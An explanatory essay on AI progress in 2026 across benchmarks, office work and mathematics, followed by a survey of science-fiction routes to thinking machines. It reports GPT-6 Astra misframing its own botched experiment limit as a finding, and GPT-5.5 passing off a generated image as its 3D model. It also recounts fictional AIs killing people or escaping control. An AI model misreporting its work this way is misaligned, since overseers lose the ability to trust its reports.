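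ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games played in the spring by two leading models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The models often noticed what a key did but could not work out what it was for. They also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Pong or Breakout and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while completely misunderstanding what a click did. It kept the same misunderstanding in the second level and made no progress.

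Progress was fast after that. ARC Prize's *Results* lists July scores of 7.78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports very different scores for them. The scores differed because the set-ups handle the model's memory differently. Before each move, Astra produces a long chain of reasoning that the user does not see. In the standard set-up, it loses this reasoning after the move and keeps only the notes it wrote. The second set-up uses an adapter that preserves the reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. The table gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

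| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher at the "none" effort setting than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent in the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

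The higher score is still legitimate, because the adapter contains no advice about the games and uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer. People also remember why they made their last move. Some earlier researchers wrote software to help models with particular games. One program raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a game of the kind it was built for, but left the model at zero on another game. But Astra's adapter helped on private games that nobody had tuned it for.

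With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to still need many more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games, and acknowledged that it was wrong. But Astra's best run cost 18,817 dollars for 55 private games, about 340 dollars a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about 13 dollars per attempt plus 5 dollars for each game they finished.

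By November, *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These figures are probably not comparable with Astra's 62.7, because the score listed for GPT-6 is its adapter score. Small systems remain far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the official competition, where a program has nine hours on a single graphics processor and no internet connection.

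ARC Prize does not call any of this AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and its games cover a narrow range of skills. The games have fixed rules, a definite way to win and no element of chance, unlike much of real life. The foundation had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's result. But its confidence about what AI lacked did not last. When it published its human results, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt," and within months Astra had outperformed the people in that dataset.

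### Mathematics

AI also made rapid progress on problems that no person had solved. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a 76,000-line version followed within days. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ran his own computer checks on both versions and confirmed that the proof also covers a wider family of functions.

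A month earlier, OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. That settles half of another Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, which concerns the smallest possible mass of a particle in the theory, was still open in late November. The expert committee that accepted the proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

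OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which leaves little room for that benchmark to measure further progress. Performance in mathematics doesn't carry over evenly to other work, even closely related work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* combines many test results into one index for each field. On these indices, Astra set a record in mathematics but scored below an older Anthropic model in software engineering.

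### Freelance projects and office work

Most paid work has no answer that a computer can check. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how much of this work AI can do from start to finish. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Professionals had spent an average of at least 25 hours on each project, and the work was worth over 140,000 dollars in total. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

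In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead by July 2026 with 15.8 per cent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the leading system still failed on nearly three projects in five.

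In one of the Center's examples of failure from July, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5 produced attractive pictures, but close up the prongs that held the stone were crude. In another, an architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a misshapen, unfinished three-dimensional model of a redesigned bathroom. The picture it delivered was supposed to show that model but came from an image generator, and it would have satisfied a client who looked at nothing else.

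Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test on its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research article and planning an experiment. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they apply to one another's work.

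*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the tasks' requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. While running a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 put too much information on a chart, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

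*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, though the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people.

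In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes about using AI, describes the same weakness in Fable 5.2. He asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable did research and design work that he thought would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was dull, the second was a childish game, and Fable identified neither problem until he pointed it out. It then fixed each one in minutes. Mollick calls Fable "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He admits that this leaves out a large part of most jobs.

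### Long tasks and reliability

An employer also needs to know how often a system will succeed. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate how long a task can take people before a model's success rate falls to half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put that length at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. For an 80 per cent success rate, the length was about 15 minutes.

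The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional stretch of a certain length, just as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life. If the model succeeds half the time on tasks of length *T*, the length at which it succeeds with probability *p* is:

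*T* × log(*p*) / log(0.5)

For 80 per cent reliability, the task length is about a third of *T*, and for 99 per cent it is one sixty-ninth. By spring 2026 METR had measured a model that could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80 per cent reliability. On Ord's assumption, the same model would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes.

That estimate could be too pessimistic. A model that tests its own code can catch a mistake before it ruins the task, and the user can run the model several times and keep the attempt that works. Both remedies need a reliable way to tell good work from bad, which programmers often have and architects usually don't. Task length also matters less outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that, on the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art that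 would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

### Learning that lasts

A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week can avoid it in the second. A language model's connection strengths usually stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns while working has to fit into the text it can see, which has a maximum length. When that text fills up, the system replaces older material with a summary, which developers call compaction, and the model loses any detail that isn't in the summary or its notes.

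Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of how well models learn this way. A model plays the obscure board game Earthborne Rangers ten times, keeping notes as it goes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of a possible 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games. One game takes an experienced person two to four hours. To separate learning from existing ability, Epoch also runs each model with only two games and subtracts that score from the ten-game score.

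In mid-2026 the difference was about zero or even negative, so practice had not helped. An outside audit in July found that the models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. By October, however, Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives after ten games than after two in one version of the test, and other leading models were gaining two or three. GPT-6 Astra beat the average of 13 human players and occasionally matched the best of them. At first it did so by exploiting one powerful card, as the best human player had, and Epoch then banned the card.

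The gain is real, but the same method may not take it much further. When Epoch let models play 18 games instead of ten, the extra games made little difference, although it can take a person dozens to master Earthborne Rangers. Notes may also be limited in what they can record. If Dreyfus was right, experts can't put most of their skill into words, so a pianist's notes would not turn another person into a pianist.

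Changing the connection strengths during use would get round this, but a network trained only on new material tends to lose some of what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can avoid much of the loss by mixing in old examples, which is slow and expensive to do separately for every user. Brockman considers the learning method a detail. Epoch's results support him for a board game played over a few days, but nobody has yet run a comparable test on a job that lasts years.

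### The need for data

Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning needed too much data to reach human level. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* lists this alongside other objections from the same period. Critics said neural networks could not learn what causes what, apply what they learned from one task to another, or use common sense in new situations. Brooks expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years, as some other hard problems in science have.

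Models still need enormous amounts of data. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The model therefore had more than 100,000 times as much language to learn from, yet most 13-year-olds were still better at many things. If a skill left no written record and few people had filmed it, there might never be enough examples to train a network this way.

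The comparison is less one-sided if a model's training corresponds to a person's evolution and upbringing together. The two should then be compared on how quickly they learn something new, and on ARC-AGI-3 Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the median successful person. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, that is a better result than any score on familiar material. The older objection about carrying lessons from one task to another is also much weaker now. But ARC Prize had warned that developers could improve scores by training on many invented games in the same style. If OpenAI did that, Astra learned less quickly than it appeared to.

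Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of runs of Slay the Spire, a card-based video game, at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it won 17 per cent, while the best people win about 85 per cent. The game is almost ten years old, so models have been trained on a lot of writing about it. Epoch therefore tested Astra on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 per cent of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, which is easier than the original's, while the best people win about 95 per cent. Astra could evidently play well without years of published advice, but it still played far worse than the people who had practised most.

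### Judgement without an answer key

In the spring, the ARC Prize Foundation offered a more general explanation of AI's strengths and weaknesses. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. During training, these models attempt a problem many times, and developers reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. A proof checker or a set of software tests can grade millions of attempts, but no program can reliably grade a floor plan, a business strategy or a choice of research question.

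This fits the record of 2026 well. AI did best in mathematics, where a computer could check the proofs, and worst in the parts of Epoch's work that needed taste or a sense of what mattered. It is difficult to fix this by having another AI do the grading, as the Center for AI Safety found. Its staff built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25 per cent. Discovering that the bathroom picture was fake required opening the three-dimensional files, and the AI judge could not operate the software well enough to do so. Training a model on such a judge's grades would reward convincing fakes.

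There are signs that the problem may not be permanent, though it might be if better workers always needed better judges. The automated judge put the models in nearly the right order, so it could tell better work from worse even though its standard was too low. The Center also had a second AI criticise each piece of work before submission, and the results improved. Developers can also pay people to grade work, which is slower and more expensive than running a proof checker but still provides training data.

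The strongest evidence that judgement is improving is the Remote Labor Index. None of its fields comes with an answer key, yet the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year. In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described a researcher's attempt to automate three of his own tasks, and the models failed at all three. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, a task it removed from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

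### A claimed proof of impossibility

Gaps like these might close with more work. But Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her colleagues claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no method of learning from data can produce human-like intelligence in any practical amount of time. If they are right, existing systems are "at best decoys", however well they score.

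They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations together with things a person might do in them, drawn from some distribution *D*, which specifies how likely each pair is. From these it has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, that behaves like a person in new situations. For a situation *s*, let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the smaller set of human-like ones. A program that picked behaviours at random would succeed with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The learner has to find a program that does slightly better:

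Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, and it may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learner may use any method and doesn't have to succeed every time, and its examples contain no errors. These generous terms matter to the argument because a task that is infeasible under ideal conditions should also be infeasible for a company with messy data.

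The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, under a version of the definition that allows random choices. A fast method for it would therefore give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without such a method, the time soon becomes astronomical as situations get longer, like the time a program needs to try every sequence of chess moves.

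To prove the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. Given a source of questions with yes-or-no answers, the task is to tell whether a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Anyone with a fast learner for AI-by-Learning could feed it examples from the source and test the resulting program on fresh questions. If the program beat a coin toss, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second would be. The learner would thus solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which almost no computer scientist believes is possible.

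In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified the weak point in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. The proof works only if the learner can handle every source that might appear in Hirahara's problem, including sources whose rules resemble a secret code. Human-like AI needs to learn from only one kind of source, human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues assume, without justification, that human behaviour is as hard to learn from as the hardest of these sources.

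No fast method can learn every possible way of sorting photographs into two groups, because some groupings would follow a rule as hard to find as an encryption key. This limit doesn't prevent neural networks from learning to separate cats from dogs, because that grouping depends on visible features such as ears and snouts.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour is far more complicated than pictures of pets, and that nobody has shown it to be one of the easy cases. That is correct, but it means their proof leaves the question of impossibility open. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. It would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" from which someone could show that human behaviour is hard to learn. It would also have to show that the biases of real learning systems, which all favour some patterns over others, do not suit human behaviour. Even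 a repaired proof would apply only to machines that behave like people, and a machine could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter without doing so.

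## Which shortcuts did science fiction imagine?

Science fiction writers often need a thinking machine in a story but have no theory of how to build one. Some assume that engineers worked it out. Others let their characters take a shortcut by finding a design, copying a person, or growing something until it thinks. These stories can help show what a shortcut would require, though they can't prove that it would work, because the author decides what happens. A character who doesn't have to design a mind usually depends on something else that the author leaves unexplained.

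### A design from elsewhere

In 1961 the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a serial by the cosmologist Fred Hoyle and the television producer John Elliot. Scientists detect a radio signal from another galaxy that contains instructions for an advanced computer. They build the computer, which gives them instructions for making a living creature, a young woman called Andromeda. Turchin summarises the rest of the plot, from the novel of the same name, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. Andromeda and the computer create new technology for the military, and people's greed for it overcomes their early suspicions about the aliens. When the main characters realise that the computer is hostile, they destroy it, and Andromeda dies.

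These scientists only have to follow a plan, as engineers do every day. They don't need a theory of intelligence, because Hoyle and Elliot have aliens in another galaxy solve the hard part before the story begins, either with such a theory or with a shortcut of their own. The scientists still have to understand the plan, though they share no language with its senders.

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the shortcut is to study a chip from the future. The chip belonged to a machine that was sent back in time in the first film and crushed in a Los Angeles factory press. The technology company Cyberdyne kept it, and one of its engineers, Miles Dyson, is using it to develop a revolutionary processor. The chip doesn't run, but he says it gave his team ideas they would not have had otherwise. His processor will lead to Skynet, a military AI that tries to exterminate humanity and later sends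 the machine back in time. The chip and Skynet's technology are therefore each derived from the other, so nobody ever invents the design.

The time loop removes the work of invention completely, which no real process of copying could do. Even if Dyson's team could learn that much from a broken chip, someone would still have to supply a program or a way of learning to turn a processor into a mind. The film takes another shortcut here by having Skynet learn by itself after the military switches it on and become self-aware within weeks.

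In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a novel by the mathematician Vernor Vinge, archaeologists in space dig up an ancient, hostile AI. In Carl Sagan's *Contact* (1985), as in *A for Andromeda*, a message from space contains instructions for building a machine, but Sagan's machine is for travel and does not think.

### Could a real signal carry an AI?

Alexey Turchin believes that something like Hoyle and Elliot's plot could happen. He first made the case in a talk summarised in IEET's *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?* (2010). SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and he considers listening for signals more dangerous than sending them. He assumes that other civilisations exist, close enough to reach Earth by radio but too far away to travel here, and that an AI can be an ordinary computer program, small enough to transmit.

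In his later paper, Turchin describes how the senders could explain such a program to strangers. A bright, obviously artificial beacon would attract astronomers to a weaker transmitter nearby, which would repeat a long string of ones and zeros. The first part of the string would encode pictures line by line, like an early television signal. Anyone who can receive radio knows about electronic components, so the pictures could show a component beside its symbol. A circuit diagram for a computer would follow, and then the program. The computer could be as simple as a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a few fixed rules and can in principle run any program a larger computer can, only more slowly. The receivers could simulate it on a computer they already had instead of building it.

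The message would also need to give people a reason to run the program. Turchin suggests several kinds of bait, including cures for disease, power over rivals, protection from a hostile civilisation, and access to a galactic internet. He expects most people to see the danger, but it would take only one willing group to run the program. Governments might also race to decode the message for fear that another country would do so first.

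The size of the program is a more serious problem than he allows. He suggests sending 100 bits a second, and relies on an estimate by Richard Carrigan of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory that a human mind amounts to about one gigabyte, or 8 × 10⁹ bits. The transmission would then take:

8 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 100 bits per second = 8 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two and a half years

One gigabyte looks much too small for a human-level AI. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and at one byte per synapse the transmission would take about 250,000 years. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which is well short of human-level, has 405 billion connection strengths. These usually take up about 800 gigabytes, which would take some 2,000 years to transmit. A more powerful transmitter, sending a million bits a second, could send Llama 3 in 75 days. Turchin's other answer is a "seed AI", a small program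 that learns and improves itself after it arrives. Nobody knows whether such a program could be that small.

In *how not to download a sinister alien a.i*, a December 2010 blog post from World of Weird Things, an unnamed computing writer rejects the idea of downloading an alien AI. The writer argues that computers can turn ones and zeros into text only because people have agreed on dozens of standards, which aliens would not know. Even a simple hello might take years to decipher, and nobody could write software for an alien machine without a manual. The writer also doubts that anyone would spend billions on a device of unknown purpose, or that the senders could hide its purpose from the engineers who built it, and adds that people could unplug it as a last resort.

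Some of these objections can be answered. A message that defines its own simple computer doesn't need human standards, and a simulation on existing hardware wouldn't cost billions. Engineers might not spot the program's purpose, because if the AI were a neural network, its purpose would lie somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. The objection about deciphering is harder to answer. Turchin says there is "no doubt" that people would recognise the pictures, but his main evidence is that eyes evolved independently many times on Earth. That makes it likely that aliens can see, but it doesn't show that people would understand their diagrams.

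Carrigan had earlier worried about a more direct attack, in which a signal infects the computers that process SETI data. Programmers replied that computers keep data separate from programs, and that aliens could not guess how human software works well enough to break into it. Carrigan then wrote a second article about bait that might lure people into building something dangerous. According to the space magazine Supercluster, he called in his 2006 paper for researchers to decontaminate all SETI signals before doing anything else with them. Seth Shostak, a prominent SETI astronomer, told Turchin that he knew of the risk but did not consider it serious.

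Turchin also argues that dangerous messages may outnumber harmless ones. An AI that takes over a planet can turn it into another transmitter and copy its message, as a virus does, while a friendly greeting makes no copies. This argument holds only if such attacks sometimes work. He accepts that an offer of help might be genuine and discusses cases in which running an alien program would be the better choice. Astronomers have not confirmed any signal from another civilisation.

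### Minds copied from people

A character can use the human brain as a design instead of looking for one in space. An early example is "The Infinite Brain", in which an inventor builds an artificial copy of his own brain that goes on thinking after his death. FantLab's *Science Wonder Stories, May 1930*, a catalogue entry for the magazine issue, lists the author as John C. Campbell, not the better-known John W. Campbell. SF Encyclopedia's *Upload* says that copying personalities into computers became almost a cliché in the years after 1981, when Vinge used it in *True Names*.

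A perfect copy of a human brain would think like the original even if nobody understood why. Its makers would still have to know which details of the brain matter, record all of them, and run the result. Most authors invent a scanner and say little more about the process. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), unusually, a shortage of computing power shapes the plot. Egan calls the scanned people "Copies", and even the richest run about seventeen times slower than a living brain, while poorer ones run slower still. A year of ordinary time gives a rich Copy about three weeks of experience. Such a mind could do the work of an investment adviser or a scientist as well as a human could, but often too late to be useful.

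Justina Robson is more doubtful that a mind can be copied into a computer. In her *Silver Screen* (1999), a character who longs to move into one becomes a mixture of fixed human memories and an alien machine mind, which doesn't go on thinking as the person would have.

The story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, assumes that brain scanning works and follows what people do with a scan. It is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first runnable scan of a human brain, made in 2031 from Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) describes how the scan's users have to manage it. They tell it that the year is 2033 and that the real Acevedo is still alive, because the truth distresses it and makes it less cooperative. It performs worse from the early 2060s because it knows nothing about the decades since the scan. By 2075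 users have to address it in old-fashioned English or Spanish.

Copying a brain therefore gives users a particular person, with that person's needs and outdated knowledge, but no instructions for changing the mind. Someone who had designed a mind might know how to update it or remove its distress. Mercator compares the scan to a language model, which also knows little about events after its training unless someone supplies newer information. In 2023, Snapchat's chatbot still named Elizabeth II as the ruler of England. He adds that language models don't simulate brains, and that the two systems are alike in how people use them. In a post about the story, qntm insisted that "Lena" is not about uploading, and Mercator thinks it is really about automation and treating people as tools.

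### Waking up by size alone

In another group of stories, engineers build a very large machine for some ordinary purpose, and it starts to think without anyone intending it. Unlike copying, this shortcut doesn't start from something that already thinks.

*Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020) reprints most of Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), an extreme example of the idea that connecting enough machines creates a mind. Engineers connect all the computers on 96 billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. "Yes, *now* there is a God," it replies, and kills the man who reaches for the switch. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the mid-1960s, satellites join the world's telephone networks, and soon afterwards every telephone rings at once. Engineers compare the network's switches with the neurons in a brain and conclude that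 the ringing was the cry of a newborn mind.

In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer wakes up after it has grown large enough. The authorities on the Moon keep adding hardware to their central computer so that it can take over more jobs. The narrator, who repairs it, says that a human brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and that the computer woke up when it had more than one and a half times as many artificial ones. Brains have about 86 billion neurons, so Heinlein's threshold was too low, but a correct one would not make the idea more plausible. A brain's abilities depend on how its neurons connect and what it has learned, and Heinlein's computer gains both simply because engineers add enough parts.

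The idea that a large enough computer could start thinking on its own has some appeal because larger systems sometimes gain abilities that nobody planned. Language models gained such abilities as developers made them bigger, but the developers were also training them on huge amounts of text. Processors have matched Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power without starting to think on their own.

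Vinge took seriously the idea that a machine could wake up once it grew large enough, yet one of his own examples counts against it. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. More speed gives more of the same kind of thought, so someone would also have to rewire the dog's mind.

### Evolution and upbringing

Evolution has already produced intelligence once, without a designer. In Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008), the billionaire Daniel Cliff tries to repeat this inside a computer. He fills a simulated world with simple crab-like creatures and lets them compete until they can think. A researcher he wants to hire refuses because so many creatures would suffer and die in the process. The survivors become intelligent and eventually escape his control. Egan had already used the idea in *Permutation City*, where insect-like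 beings evolve intelligence on a simulated planet.

Cliff does not need to know how intelligence works, but he has to create a world that rewards it. Most species on Earth have done well without much intelligence, so competition alone does not guarantee that it will evolve. Egan deals with the other large obstacle, the amount of computing required, by giving Cliff a processor far faster than anyone else's. The novelist David Brin writes in his essay *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* that evolving AI in full simulated worlds would take "massively more computer resources" than other approaches.

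In Ted Chiang's novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010), a company sells "digients", software creatures that start out knowing almost nothing and learn from their owners, as pets or small children do. The company fails, but a few owners spend years bringing up their digients. One of them, a former zookeeper named Ana, comes to believe that experience cannot be compressed, and that someone has to spend twenty years on a mind to give it the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world.

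Raising an AI like a child would avoid Doug Lenat's problem of writing common sense down, because the AI would pick it up by living, as the digients do in Chiang's story. But the AI must first be able to learn from an upbringing, and the story begins after programmers have built digients that can. Alan Turing proposed the same division of labour in 1950, when he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's mind would be simple enough to program easily. Chiang is much less hopeful about the education, which takes most of his characters' time and affection and threatens to use up their money.

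Brin argues that AI might need child-like robot bodies and foster families. He points out that human childhood grew much longer over the last million years or so, and suggests that children become intelligent largely by crawling, falling and handling things while adults look after them. He calls this the only route that has demonstrably led to intelligence, perhaps twenty billion times. That count is misleading because every one of those children was born with a human brain, and pet dogs raised the same way have never developed human intelligence.

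### Novelists who listed the routes

Vinge and Brin both wrote about these routes as serious possibilities, outside their fiction. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
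- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single intelligence.
- People work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge called the result the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast mainly on hardware. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen if that minority was right.

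The second item on Vinge's list is the premise of Clarke's story. Vinge thought the change might surprise even the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic!" The last two items are a different kind of shortcut because they start from people, who are already intelligent. He thought this might well be much easier than building an AI from nothing, since "the hardest development problems have already been solved" in humans. Much the same argument supports copying a brain, which Vinge left off the list even though he had written about it in *True Names* twelve years earlier.

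Brin's list has six routes. Two, hand-designed systems and the improvement of people or animals, overlap with Vinge's. The other four are evolution and neural networks, accidental emergence, brain emulation, and giving robots a childhood. He illustrates emergence with the *Terminator* films, but thinks a military system is an unlikely place for it because "generals and admirals love off-switches". He worries more about the programs that trading firms secretly develop to buy and sell shares at high speed. Neither list includes a design that someone finds or receives, probably because no laboratory can plan to find one.

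Ideas also passed from research into fiction. Vinge wrote in 1993 that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the concrete effects of the Singularity, because when they tried to work out the future carefully, they soon reached a point beyond which they could not imagine it. In a 2012 lecture that Hipple quotes, he gave the more practical reason that many readers now considered the Singularity very likely, so an author who left it out of a supposedly realistic future would be "in trouble with those readers". But a story set after the Singularity was hard to write, because its most important characters would be too intelligent for ordinary people to understand.

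Vinge took his reason for expecting such rapid change from I. J. Good's 1965 paper. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still.

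## Could evolution, or AI itself, do the designing?

I. J. Good wanted a machine to do the design work, but his plan begins with a machine already cleverer than its makers. Evolution began with no intelligence and still produced the human brain. Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, among others, concluded that engineers should be able to do the same before long.

### The argument from evolution

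Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. One treats evolution as evidence about how hard the problem is. If a blind process produced a working design for a mind, such designs can't be extremely rare, and people who can plan ahead should find one too, perhaps by quite different methods. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

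The other version is to repeat evolution's search, as the billionaire does in Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights". An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes many variants of a design, tests them, discards the worst, and repeats the process with altered copies of the best. Nobody has to know why the survivors work. But the method needs enough computing power to match what natural selection did, and one can estimate how much that is.

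### How much computing evolution would take

Testing normally takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary search, and to test a brain the computer has to run it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore began by estimating the number of neurons alive at any one time. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom raised this tenfold, to 10²⁵, to cover all other animals. People hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

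A very simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a billion years (about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds) is a generous allowance:

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds = 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations

To finish in a year, a computer would have to do 10³⁷ operations a second. Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom were writing, did 10¹⁶. Their estimates vary widely because nobody knows how much detail the model needs. One that lumps neurons together might need a thousandth as much computing, and a very detailed one ten million times as much. They give the bottom of the range as 10³¹ operations a second, but multiplying their own inputs gives 10³⁴.

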